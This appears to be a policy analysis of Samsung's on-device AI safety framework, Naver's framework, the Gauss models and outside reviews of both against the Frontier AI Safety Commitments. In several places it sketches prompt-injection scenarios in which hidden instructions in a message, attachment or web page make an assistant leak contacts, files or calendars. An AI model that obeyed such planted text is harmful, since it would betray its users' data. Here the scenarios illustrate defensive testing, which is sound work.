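The first process, "data and model governance", is largely record-keeping. Samsung's staff plan what data they need, assess its quality and risks, monitor its acquisition, verify it, and register it. They then track it with a "data card", a standard form that documents a dataset. Models get a similar "model card", along with a safety checklist and an assessment of fairness, transparency and accountability. If a phone's assistant started giving rude answers to people who write in a regional dialect, for example,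 good records would help engineers find the data that caused the problem.

In the second process, every AI model undergoes a safety assessment. Samsung uses public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and a red team simulates attacks. A hypothetical attack on a phone might be a text message with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant send the owner's contacts to a stranger when it summarises the message. The testing has four phases, which build on the procedure Samsung already used for software security:

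1. **Planning.** The evaluators meet the developers of the model and the wider system to work out the likely threats. They set the goals and scope of the tests and find the resources for them.
2. **Analysis and design.** They assess the risks of the particular model, then choose suitable benchmarks and "reference models" to compare it with. For the red-teaming, they study the system's security requirements and design hostile tests.
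3. **Evaluation and testing.** They run the benchmarks on the model and compare it with the reference models. The red team attacks by hand and with automated tools, in an isolated copy of the system so that the tests can't disrupt the live one. Developers receive interim reports and can point out where the tests have missed their goals.
4. **Operation and maintenance.** After the final report, the evaluators plan a re-assessment to check that the developers have fixed the weaknesses. Before it takes place, the development team considers remedies, such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one to deploy, and adopts the one it finds most appropriate.

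The re-assessment is the best feature of this process. Retraining can fail, or fix one fault and cause another, and a company that stopped checking once its developers reported a fix would not find out.

Samsung doesn't specify whether a product has to wait for the second test. The phrase about choosing a safer model "to deploy" suggests that testing happens before launch, but the name of the fourth phase suggests that some of it happens afterwards. The development team, which may have a launch date to meet, chooses the remedy. The evaluators can retest the model, but the framework gives them no power to block its release.

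Using reference models also has a weakness, because they show only how safe a model is relative to others. If Samsung's model gave toxic answers to 2 per cent of test prompts and the reference model to 3 per cent, Samsung would know that its model was better, but not whether 2 per cent was acceptable on a phone used by children.

The four supporting components are "model and system", "data platform", "tools" and "AI governance". The first commits Samsung to evaluating models periodically during and after their development. The second covers secure data handling. The third consists of technical resources for monitoring and evaluating AI. According to Samsung's latest sustainability report (Samsung, 2026), these include assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. The fourth covers internal policies.

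### Compared with the Commitments

| Paragraph of the Commitments | What Samsung's framework contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Safety tests for every model, repeated periodically | Severe risks; any use of outside evaluations |
| II. Thresholds | Comparison with reference models | A level of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| III. Mitigations | Retraining, or choosing a safer model | Measures tied to a threshold; security for unreleased model weights |
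| IV. Stopping | The option of deploying a different model | A promise to halt deployment or development |
| V. Investment | Updates to processes when laws change | A promise to improve the methods themselves |
| VI. Accountability | An operational team, and the AI Strategy Team that manages the processes | Who can stop a release; what resources the teams have |
| VII. Transparency | The published framework | Any plan to publish results or share them with the South Korean government |
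| VIII. Outsiders | Nothing | An explanation of whether outsiders take part |

Most of these gaps arise because Samsung's framework does not address severe risks. The Commitments called for a framework "focused on severe risks", but Samsung neither defines the term nor gives an example. Its benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and toxicity would be unlikely to detect such a risk. A model that gave correct and courteous instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen could score well on all three.

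Samsung's red team may look for such answers anyway. Samsung's web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, updated on 26 June 2026, lists "dangerous information" among the main risks of generative AI that the company evaluates, along with malfunctions, misuse, leaks of personal information, harmful content and bias. "Dangerous information" could include advice on weapons, but the page gives no further detail and the framework doesn't mention the category.

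The closest thing to a stopping rule in Samsung's framework is choosing a safer model. For example, if a team had two candidate models for a new phone and one leaked personal information, it could ship the other. The framework has no instructions for a team whose candidates all fail. It also doesn't prevent Samsung from continuing to develop a model it has judged too risky to ship, whereas paragraph IV of the Commitments would prevent this in the extreme case.

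Samsung does write firm rules of this kind for its other work. It evaluates each product's performance, reliability and safety at every stage of development and, according to the sustainability report, releases only products that meet every criterion. It also sets fixed penalties for suppliers of poor-quality parts: a warning for the first offence, a block on orders of the part for at least three months for the second, and a suspension of business for at least six months for the third. A phone with AI features presumably has to pass the general product checks, but Samsung doesn't connect those checks to its AI framework or say what would make an AI model fail them.

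Paragraph VIII would have been the easiest to satisfy. Samsung would only have had to state that it does all its evaluations in-house.

### Which promise does Samsung say it kept?

On its ethics page, Samsung says that it joined the Business Pledge in Seoul and that in Paris it "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", including by announcing the framework. The AI chapter of the 2026 sustainability report gives the same account. Neither mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

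This account is odd because the Commitments, not the Business Pledge, required a framework by the Paris summit. In the March edition of its comparison of company policies, METR (2025) named Samsung among the companies that had published documents in response to the Commitments.

Samsung could defend its version on a generous reading of the Business Pledge, which asks companies to work in line with several other initiatives, including the Commitments. The framework also fits the pledge better than it fits the stricter Commitments, since the framework and the pledge both concern managing risk inside the company and neither sets a threshold. But the framework does not fully match the pledge, whose text in "The World and Japan" Database (2024) calls for companies to "monitor and respond to AI safety incidents". Samsung has a procedure for weaknesses that its own testers find, but the framework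 includes none for incidents that customers report after a launch.

The omission could be a mix-up. Two pledges with similar names came out of the same summit a day apart, and whoever wrote the web page may have known of only one. It could also be deliberate, because a company can more comfortably claim to have fulfilled a pledge with no measurable terms. Samsung has not publicly explained the omission, and a mix-up seems at least as likely as a deliberate choice.

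The omission also does not show that Samsung has disowned the Commitments. It may have cited them elsewhere, for instance in Paris or in Korean. Its other English documents offer little evidence either way. Samsung's *AI Ethics Principles*, an older version of the material on the ethics page, refers only to "participating in AI Summits". The 2025 sustainability report (Samsung, 2025) covers the year in which the company signed both pledges, but its table of contents has no chapter on AI ethics, and AI is not one of the eight topics Samsung selected as most important to its business.

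Still, the choice of pledge affects how readers judge the framework. Someone who learned about it from the ethics page would see that Samsung had promised to manage AI risks responsibly and had then published a sensible account of how it does so. They would have no reason to look for thresholds or a promise to halt, because they wouldn't know that Samsung had agreed to write them.

### Councils, a red team and training

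Samsung's framework assigns the daily work to the AI Strategy Team, but the company reveals more about its governance on its ethics page and in its sustainability report. The team sits on the AI Governance Council with Samsung Research and the Compliance Team. The council supports and oversees AI development, provides developers with tools, and escalates important issues.

Samsung's documents differ on which committee receives those issues. The ethics page names the AI Strategy Committee, which the chief executive chairs, while the sustainability report, published the same year, names the board's Sustainability Committee. The report also calls the council the AI Governance Council and, two sentences later, the AI Ethics Council. In the older ethics document, an AI Ethics Council reports to the board committee. Samsung therefore seems to have renamed the council, and perhaps changed its reporting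 line, but left some of the old wording in the report. It is also possible that issues go to both committees.

The difference matters because the two committees have different interests. All of Samsung's independent directors, five of them in March 2026, take part in the Sustainability Committee, and they don't have products to sell. A chief executive does, but can also order a team to fix or drop a product the same day. The best arrangement would probably use both. (Samsung has two chief executives and doesn't say which of them chairs the AI committee.)

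The AI red team tests for the generative AI risks listed above. Samsung doesn't disclose the team's size, whether it is independent of the developers, or what it has found. Since 2024, Samsung has required all employees to take AI ethics training, with special courses for AI experts. The training covers global trends in ethics and regulation as well as Samsung's own guidelines.

The sustainability report gives one example of Samsung applying these principles in a product. For Bixby, its voice assistant, Samsung keeps a database of sensitive words on subjects such as religion, race, gender and crime, and has built software to recognise them. It adapts the policy to each country's laws and customs, tests the software by searching for sensitive words, and updates the database as social issues change. This should prevent some offensive answers, but a word list is a poor defence against a determined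 attacker, who can usually describe a thing without naming it.

### What the certificates cover

In 2023, Samsung's home appliance division became the first organisation in Korea to receive certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'*, the Korean Standards Association assessed whether the division properly managed security, fairness, transparency and the quality of its data and systems, from the planning of an AI appliance to its disposal. LG Electronics, whose appliance division obtained the same certificate in January 2024, says the items examined include a company's AI policy and how it assesses and treats AI risks.

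The certificate is evidence from outside the company that the division had an orderly way of managing AI. It doesn't show how a particular model performed in a safety test or what level of risk Samsung would refuse to accept. It also covers only one division, and Samsung received it before signing the Commitments.

In March 2026, the Norwegian certification body Nemko awarded its "AI Trust Mark" to Samsung's remote diagnosis service for faulty appliances, the first service in South Korea to receive it. Asia Business Daily reported that Nemko's review draws on the European AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Samsung therefore submits some of its AI to outside evaluators, even though its framework has no role for them. However, a service that diagnoses appliance faults is very unlikely to pose a severe risk.

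### The case for a framework about devices

Samsung arguably wrote the right document for its business. Most of its customers buy phones, televisions and appliances, and a model that must fit in a phone's memory and run on its battery will generally be much weaker than the largest models in data centres. It is far more likely to leak a private message or misunderstand an elderly user than to help anyone build a weapon, and a biological weapons threshold for a home appliance would serve no purpose. Samsung's ethics principles call for prevention "in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose", which for these products means working mainly on privacy, reliability and security.

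When AI runs on the device, the data doesn't have to travel to a server, which, as Samsung's *[AI Leadership] ① Revolutionising Everyday Devices Using On-Device AI* (2024) points out, reduces concerns about leaks. But Samsung can't watch for misuse of a model that works offline. The company does provide security updates for Galaxy phones for up to seven years, and could presumably use updates to replace a faulty model.

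This is persuasive for AI that runs on devices, but Samsung's products also rely partly on data centres. Only the smallest of the three Gauss2 models was meant for hardware with little computing power. In January 2026 the company described a "hybrid" approach that keeps personal data on the device where possible and uses the cloud when a task needs more speed or scale, according to Daily Excelsior's *Samsung to focus on hybrid AI, open collaborations, Knox security*. The framework leaves out this cloud AI, which may be the most powerful AI that a Samsung customer uses.

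Proportionality also requires some estimate of the risk. Samsung could have its red team test whether the model in its latest phone helps more with dangerous chemistry than an ordinary web search does. If it doesn't, as seems likely, Samsung could publish that result and explain what change in the model would make it test again. This would take perhaps half a page. The need for it will grow, since Samsung was already writing in December 2024 that on-device AI had moved beyond simple functions.

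## What is publicly known about the testing of Samsung's Gauss models

Samsung's main announcements about Gauss report how many of its developers use the models but contain no safety scores. If Samsung follows its 2025 framework, it must have much more information about safety testing than these announcements contain.

### From Gauss to Gauss 4

Samsung banned outside generative AI tools in May 2023 after employees reportedly entered sensitive data into ChatGPT, and The Decoder considered this the likely origin of Gauss. In December 2024, Samsung said one reason for having its own model was to handle internal information securely.

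| Version | First reported | Purpose | Where it runs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss Language, Code and Image | November 2023 | Writing and translation; coding; making and editing images | Not stated for each model; Samsung also presented on-device uses | Samsung staff |
| Gauss2 Compact | November 2024 | Work on devices with little computing power | On the device | No product named at launch |
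| Gauss2 Balanced | November 2024 | Generating text and code | Cloud | Samsung staff, apparently |
| Gauss2 Supreme | November 2024 | Demanding services, especially office work | Cloud | Samsung staff, apparently |
| Gauss 2.3, Gauss 2.3 Think and Gauss O Flash | November 2025 | Building AI agents | Not stated | Samsung staff |
| Gauss 3.8 3B and Gauss 4 E2B | November 2026, in test code | Not announced | Probably phones | Samsung engineers, apparently |
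| GaussA, in 26B and 30B versions | November 2026, in test code | Not announced; probably AI agents | Probably servers | Samsung engineers, apparently |

The entries for 2025 and 2026 rest on press reports. Shaik (2025), in *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models*, relied on the Korean outlet TheElec for information about the 2.3 generation. TecStudio reported that the website SammyGuru found the 2026 model names in two apps for One UI 9.5, Samsung's phone software. Gizchina, in *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026), warned readers not to expect the features on every Galaxy phone yet.

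The names give a rough idea of where the newest models would run. "30B" usually means 30 billion parameters, and "FP8", which appears in one of the GaussA names, usually means that each parameter takes up one byte:

30 × 10⁹ parameters × 1 byte = 30 gigabytes

An expensive phone typically has 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory, so this model almost certainly needs a server. By the same convention, "26B-A4B" describes a model with 26 billion parameters that uses 4 billion for each request. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the machine normally keeps all 26 billion in memory. "E2B" suggests about 2 billion effective parameters, which a phone could run, and one of the apps checks whether the phone has a Gauss model file. Samsung hasn't confirmed that it follows these conventions.

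### Who uses Gauss, and how much

Samsung reported in November 2024 that 60 per cent of developers in its device division were using the coding assistant code.i, and that monthly use had quadrupled since the launch the previous December. The growth figure is less impressive than the 60 per cent share, since most services have few users in their first month. The assistant uses a specialised model that Samsung trained on its own code, data and processes.

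Office staff have the Gauss Portal, a chatbot that summarises documents, translates and drafts emails. Samsung extended it to overseas subsidiaries in April 2024. By late 2025, according to Shaik, staff could also build AI agents by dragging and dropping components, and try out Sirius, a search service for internal knowledge. Use of a newer image model had risen by 153 per cent, but without a starting figure it is unclear how many people use it.

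Since August 2024, Gauss has also sorted and summarised customers' calls for Samsung's call-centre staff. A bad summary could affect the safety of customers who never chose to use Gauss. If a caller reports that a charger caught fire and Gauss summarises this only as a charger that stopped working, the next employee may treat an emergency as a routine return.

Gauss lost its privileged position in June 2026, when the device division officially adopted outside AI services. Staff must complete security training before using these services, according to 머니투데이's *삼성전자 DX직원 '외부 AI' 쓴다…내달 공식 도입* (2026). The training is a sensible precaution against another leak, but it does not test the models.

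### The published record on testing

Samsung had an AI red team before it signed the Commitments. When it presented Gauss in November 2023, Samsung said the team worked on security and privacy problems at every stage from data collection to model output. It didn't describe any attacks or say how often they succeeded.

Samsung compared Gauss2 Balanced and Supreme with leading open-source models but did not name the rivals or publish scores. It also said its own models worked 1.5 to 3 times faster. The Asia Business Daily's *Smarter 'Gaus' Released... Samsung Electronics Unveils 2nd Generation Generative AI Model* (2024) repeated the claims without adding numbers. Even the full results would have given readers little information about safety.

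The closest thing to a public data card is Samsung's summary of its training data, dated 1 January 2026. Samsung (2026) says it trained its generative AI on roughly 1 trillion "data points" from public, purchased and synthetic sources. It also says that some of the datasets may contain personal information and that it filters out inappropriate content. The summary covers all of Samsung's own generative AI and doesn't mention Gauss. It also doesn't define a data point, which could be a photograph or a fragment of a word, so readers can't compare the total with the token counts that Naver reports. The summary is too general to help an engineer find out why one model insults people from a particular region.

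| Material | What the framework calls for inside Samsung | What Samsung has published |
|---|---|---|
| Data cards | Standard records of datasets | A summary for all its generative AI; no card found for a Gauss dataset |
| Model cards | Standard records of models | None found for Gauss |
| Benchmark results | Tests of toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability | Claims about performance and speed; no safety scores found for Gauss |
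| Red-team reports | Simulated attacks, a final report and a re-assessment | A description of the team's work; no results found for Gauss |

The middle column lists what should exist if Samsung follows its framework, but the framework doesn't commit Samsung to publishing any of it. "None found" also doesn't mean that none exists. Three searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for safety evaluations of Gauss, experiments that used Gauss, and work on code.i found no paper that tests a Gauss model. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the purpose and languages of Gauss in a sentence. Nobody searched separately for Gauss model cards, data cards or red-team reports by name, so some may be public.

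Outsiders can't easily test Gauss and Gauss2 themselves, because Samsung's announcements of the models don't include a release of the weights like the one Naver made for its 32B model.

### A safety test from Samsung Research

Samsung's researchers have published a way of testing other companies' models. *TRUEBench* (Park, Song et al., 2025) evaluates 31 language models as office assistants, using 1,329 examples in 12 languages. The researchers chose its ten categories after studying how people used an assistant inside the company, and more than 40 in-house annotators wrote the prompts. One category is safety, and some of its prompts contain potentially harmful material.

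Each example comes with a checklist. OpenAI's o3 model judges the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The best-known result is that of OpenAI's o1, which passed 69.07 per cent of the examples overall. In the safety category, every model scored below 60 per cent.

That sounds alarming, but the all-or-nothing rule makes low scores likely. Suppose a checklist has five requirements and a model has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing is

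0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. A model could refuse a dangerous request and still fail because it answered in the wrong language. The safety score therefore doesn't mean that over 40 per cent of the answers were harmful.

Samsung Research's *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of office work, does not mention Gauss in its abstract or introduction. Samsung could presumably run the test on Gauss in an afternoon, and may have done so many times. A published score would let readers compare Gauss with the other models on TRUEBench's public leaderboard, but they would learn very little from it about whether Gauss could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

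### Server models in a framework for devices

Read literally, Samsung's framework for on-device AI covers Gauss2 Compact but not the more capable cloud models, Balanced and Supreme.

Samsung could easily apply the same four phases of testing to a server model, and may already do so. But the two kinds of model need different precautions. With a server model, Samsung can log requests, block an employee who misuses it and switch off a faulty version for everyone within minutes. A server model can also be far more capable, though, and one break-in could expose a whole department's private documents.

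The agent-building tool is harder to fit into the framework because testers can examine a model before staff receive it, but they can't examine every agent staff later build from it. If a marketing employee connected a Gauss agent to an email account and a folder of unreleased product plans, hidden instructions in a supplier's attachment might make the agent forward those plans. Samsung would need rules about what an agent may connect to, as well as a safety score for the model.

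If a version of Gauss counted as frontier AI, the Commitments would call for Samsung to set risk thresholds and a rule for when to stop developing or deploying it, even if only employees could use it.

### Which Galaxy features use Gauss

Most of the AI on Galaxy phones seems to come from Google. *Galaxy S26 could take you to the agentic AI future* (Shaik, 2025) said that Samsung relied on Google's Gemini for most AI features on its phones. Aletihad's *سامسونج" تعتزم مضاعفة الهواتف المحمولة المزودة بالذكاء الاصطناعي في 2026* (2026) also described Galaxy AI, Samsung's name for these features, as running largely on Gemini. Samsung had put Gemini-backed features on about 400 million phones and tablets by the end of 2025 and planned to reach 800 million in 2026, according to Inc. Russia (2026), which cited a Reuters interview with Samsung's co-chief executive, Roh Tae-moon.

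Gauss's role in Galaxy AI is less clear. Android Authority described Gauss as the model that powers Galaxy AI features, while PhoneArena noted that Samsung had always presented Galaxy AI as a joint effort with Google. Both can be partly right, because Galaxy AI covers many features and Samsung doesn't publish which model powers each one.

| Feature | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most Galaxy AI features | Google's Gemini | Press reports |
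| Photo Ambient, a wallpaper that changes with the time and weather | Samsung's own image model, not identified as Gauss | Samsung, December 2024 |
| Some on-device translation, summarising and image editing | Samsung's own models, not identified as Gauss | Samsung's training-data summary |
| Notification summaries | Gauss | A leak about a feature that Samsung had disabled |
| A choice of AI agent on the home screen | Gemini, Perplexity or Gauss | Leaked code |
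| Agent features in One UI 9.5 | Gauss, Gemini, Claude and GPT models, all under test | Test code |

The leak about notification summaries comes from Android Central's *Galaxy S26 may debut with software features currently hidden* and describes unreleased software. In February 2026, Samsung confirmed the general direction in *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026), when it added another company's agent to its phones and promised users more choice. For now, the image model behind the wallpaper is the best-documented case of customers using Samsung's own generative AI, and it is very far from posing a severe risk.

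### Responsibility for a supplier's model

Suppose a Galaxy owner asks a Gemini-based assistant to book a restaurant, and the restaurant's web page contains hidden text telling AI systems to copy the visitor's calendar. Both companies have a chance to stop this attack. Google can train Gemini to ignore such text. Samsung can't train Gemini, but it can test the attack before launch, prevent the assistant from opening the calendar during a booking, or make it ask the owner first.

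Google has published separate security material for its phone agent, Gemini Intelligence, which acts only on the user's explicit command and only in permitted apps, according to razomua.media's *Samsung Makes Foldable Flagship Its First Entry Point for Google's AI Agent*. The article also notes that hidden instructions remain an open risk.

For severe risks, the supplier has more of the responsibility. A model's ability to answer questions about dangerous chemistry comes mainly from its training, which Google controls, and Google can test the model with its safeguards removed. Samsung can filter the answers or choose another supplier. Google also signed the Commitments, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models appear in Samsung's test menu. Perplexity, one of the choices in the leaked code, did not sign them.

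Samsung still has duties because the Commitments refer to deploying "a model or system", and an assistant that Samsung builds around Gemini is arguably a system. Its tests can also go out of date, since a supplier can change a cloud model overnight. Samsung would have to repeat its tests often enough to catch such changes or get advance notice of them, which its contracts may already require.

Phone owners would benefit from knowing whose model they are using. Samsung (2026) reported that the AI entrepreneur Allie Miller told a Samsung panel in January 2026 that people wanted to know which features used AI at all and whether a model ran on their device or in the cloud. Labels that give this information should also name the model's supplier. Samsung's summary of training data excludes third parties' AI, so without the supplier's name, someone worried about a feature can't tell whether the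 summary applies to it.

The test menu in One UI 9.5 suggests that Samsung could compare suppliers on safety fairly easily. TecStudio reported that SammyGuru thought the menu's most likely purpose was to let engineers run the same agent on different models. They could give each model the same set of hidden instructions and count how often it followed them.

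## How outside reviewers judged the two companies, and the reply that neither builds frontier AI

Three organisations have reviewed the signatories' frameworks: METR, SaferAI (which rates how AI companies manage risk) and the Midas Project (a watchdog). Naver came near the bottom of the METR and SaferAI reviews, neither of which graded Samsung. All three reviews predate ASF 2.0, so any findings about Naver apply to its 2024 framework.

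### Five elements out of nine

For its December 2025 comparison, METR listed nine elements that frontier safety policies tend to contain and checked twelve policies for each one. It recorded whether each element was present but didn't grade its quality.

Naver's framework had five of the nine: safeguards for deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a way of updating the policy. It lacked capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and "full capability elicitation", which means testing a model hard enough to bring out everything it can do. If a model refuses one request for a nerve agent recipe, the tester still doesn't know what an attacker could get by asking many times or by retraining the model to stop refusing.

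Three of Naver's five elements appear in all twelve policies. The other two, conditions for halting deployment and an evaluation timetable, are missing from some of the other policies, but Naver dropped or loosened both in ASF 2.0. METR might still credit ASF 2.0 with a timetable, since Naver promises to test services before and after launch.

### Ten per cent

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve documents for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 per cent (met to the highest possible standard), giving a firm promise more credit than a phrase like "may consider". Two researchers scored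 the documents first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

The table sets their overall scores beside the number of METR's nine elements in each policy.

| Company | Elements present, out of nine | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
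| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The median score is 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so Naver's 10 per cent is low by the industry's standards. But the gaps between Magic, Naver and Cohere are too small to mean much. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that other reviewers rank Google DeepMind above Meta, while they rank Meta higher. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

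Naver scored 7 per cent for identifying risks, 7 for analysing and evaluating them, 8 for treating them and 18 for governance. The four dimensions have equal weight, so its overall score was 10 per cent.

About a third of that total comes from two criteria on which Naver scored 90 per cent. One is how often it evaluates its models. This criterion counts for 25 per cent of a group on monitoring risk, which counts for 40 per cent of a larger group on continuous monitoring. That larger group makes up half of one of the four dimensions:

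0.90 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 ≈ 0.011

So the timetable earned Naver 1.1 percentage points. The other criterion is oversight by a board committee:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 0.023

That added about 2.3 points.

Both marks look generous. Naver's board hears only about the risks that a working group passes on. If the reviewers had given 50 per cent for that reason, Naver's total would have fallen by a full point. Naver also sets a three-month timetable without specifying what it will measure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

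At the other extreme, Naver got 0 per cent for protecting its models from theft, because the framework doesn't mention the subject. Amazon got 74 per cent, the highest mark, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. If Naver had done as well, it would have gained

0.74 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.25 ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. Naver presumably has some security already, so it could have raised its score by almost a third just by writing down what it does.

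The marks also depend on which language the reviewers read. They quote the English text, including the phrase "calculate the probability of risks", which helped Naver earn 10 per cent on a criterion about modelling how harm might occur. The Korean text doesn't mention calculating probability, though it is firmer on quarterly evaluation. Neither difference could have changed the total much.

METR's and SaferAI's findings on halting are compatible. METR counts conditions for halting deployment as present because Naver promises to withhold some risky systems. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI give Naver only 10 per cent on their criterion for halting because the company sets no level that would trigger a halt and never mentions halting development.

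ASF 2.0 would probably lose the 1.1 points for the timetable and some of the marks for deployment decisions. It might gain a little for its promises to consult independent experts and report regularly.

### Why Samsung has no score

METR's index of published policies lists Naver's framework with those of the other eleven companies. After the list of signatories that have published nothing, METR notes separately that Samsung "has published an on-device AI Safety Framework". METR thus places Samsung in neither group, without giving a reason.

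Stelling and colleagues chose companies that had kept their promise in Seoul to publish a framework. In explaining their selection, they name twelve that had and six that hadn't, but don't mention the other two of the twenty signatories, Samsung and IBM. They refer readers to METR for a list of frameworks and may have followed its classification, in which case the two omissions reflect a single judgement.

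The likely reason is that Samsung wrote about devices and everyday faults. That can't be the whole explanation, because METR includes Cohere, whose framework covers malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs but rejects most of the usual catastrophic risks. Cohere does at least explain this choice, arguing that research on whether such dangers will arise still uses immature methods.

Samsung's framework would do about as badly as Cohere's on METR's list of nine elements. A lenient reader would credit it with at least two, for assigning responsibility and providing for updates, and might add two more for its periodic testing and its option of retraining a faulty model. A strict reader would credit none, because Samsung doesn't apply any of these measures to severe risks.

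Leaving Samsung out unfortunately gives a company that cares only about its reputation a reason to write about something other than the loss of human control over AI. Naver tried to address that risk and publicly received a score of 10 per cent, while Samsung didn't try and received no score.

### The report card of February 2025

The Midas Project (2025) published its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline for the frameworks. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

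The press release names Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among the ten but doesn't mention Naver or Samsung, and it refers readers to the tracker's web page for individual grades. No reliable record of either company's grade turned up elsewhere. Neither framework contains a threshold, so it seems unlikely that a strict grader would have found that either company met every component, but this is an inference from the frameworks, not a reported result. The release also doesn't explain how the Midas Project assigned its letter grades, so even a known grade would be harder to interpret than SaferAI's percentages.

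### Grading a document

None of these reviews shows how carefully Naver tests its models. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and left out technical reports and internal practice. They point out that a careful company can therefore score too low if it publishes little, and a company that breaks its promises can score too high. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

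Some of Naver's marks may be too low and others too high. Its technical reports describe red-teaming in much more detail than its framework does, but it received no credit for that. It got one of its best marks for quarterly evaluations, though it has never published a result from one.

A low score is still informative because the Commitments require the document itself. A company that has privately decided when it would stop developing a model may be safe to deal with, but it has broken its promise in paragraph VII to publish how it carries out the other commitments, unless the details are too sensitive.

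### "We don't build frontier AI"

Naver and Samsung could reply to the reviewers that the Commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that neither company builds such models. If that is correct, Naver has no models that need thresholds, and Samsung was right to write about phones.

Neither company seems to have argued publicly that it doesn't build frontier AI, but the facts support that argument. HyperCLOVA X does very well in Korean but has trailed the leading American models on most other measures. Samsung compared Gauss2 only with open-source models. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Scores Perfect Marks in All AI Competitiveness Categories* reported on a ranking that put Samsung first and Naver second in South Korea, with both far behind the global leaders. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because it was based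 on patents and academic work rather than tests of models.

The signatures count against the argument that neither company builds frontier AI, though less than they might seem to. In the text archived by AGORA, the companies undertake to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. The word "their" suggests that each company had such models or expected to have them, but it could also mean "any that they may have". In that case, a company without frontier models could sign and would not be in breach before it built one.

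Even if neither company builds frontier AI, both benefited from signing the commitments publicly. Naver and Samsung appeared with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a list of leading AI companies that had promised restraint. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them. A company that believed in May 2024 that the promises didn't apply to it should have said so then.

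The claim that Naver does not build frontier AI is also harder to defend because, three months after the summit, the company called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model". In the same post, however, it described frontier models as general-purpose large language models, without comparing them to the best models. Naver may therefore have been using the term loosely in its marketing to mean a large chatbot model, rather than admitting that the Commitments applied.

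But Naver's framework, published two months before the post, uses "frontier AI" in the strict sense, for the most capable AI. Readers of both documents would reasonably conclude that HyperCLOVA X was due for evaluation every three months. Naver can't consistently call the model frontier AI and also claim the exemption. Samsung seems to have made no similar statement about Gauss.

### How far away is far enough?

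The exemption is least convincing under paragraph II, which has companies monitor how close their models are to a threshold. A company can't know that a model is far from a dangerous level unless it has defined that level and measured the distance. Neither Naver nor Samsung has published the level or the measurement, though they are probably right that their models are well short of it.

A model's knowledge of pathogens does not change when a competitor releases something better and the model no longer counts as frontier. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. It also quotes OpenAI's judgement that systems such as deep research, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

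Those systems were at the frontier in 2024 and early 2025 and have since fallen well behind it. Companies that trail the leaders by a year or two are now reaching similar levels on some tests. For example, a version of Naver's 2025 model came close to the full o1 on questions from the Korean university entrance exam. The exam tests very different knowledge from what a biological weapon would require, so the result doesn't show that the model could help with one. But it is a reason not to assume that a model is harmless because it is behind the frontier.

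A reasonable reply is that someone who wants help with a weapon will use the best model available, so a weaker one adds almost nothing to the risk. This is often true, but the best closed models come with filters and monitoring, and someone can avoid both by downloading one of Naver's open models. The added risk is probably still small, and Naver could support that conclusion by comparing its models with other open ones.

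The reply also implies an exemption for every company behind the leaders. This would work in much the same way as clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released something as dangerous. Stelling and colleagues criticise those clauses because they tie everyone's standard to the least careful developer.

On balance, the argument holds for the small models in Samsung's phones. It is weaker for Samsung's server models and weaker still for Naver, which trains large general-purpose models, releases some of them openly and has called one of them frontier AI.

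### What a modest framework could contain

A company can test its models without testing as much as OpenAI does. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a sample policy for developers whose models are "not yet at the forefront of AI capabilities and risk". It begins with cheap, preliminary evaluations. METR divides the policy into "pre-frontier measures", which include a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard thresholds", and "frontier measures", which include thresholds for hazardous capabilities. METR stresses that its sample frameworks are illustrations, not recommendations.

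A Korean company could use the three kinds of threshold as a series of filters. The table gives a hypothetical example for a Samsung phone model with about 2 billion parameters and the 500-billion-parameter model that Naver Cloud was developing in 2026.

| Filter | Phone model | Naver's large model |
|---|---|---|
| General capability: a broad public test of knowledge and reasoning | Scores far below the line; Samsung records the result and stops | Probably crosses the line; Naver goes on to the next filter |
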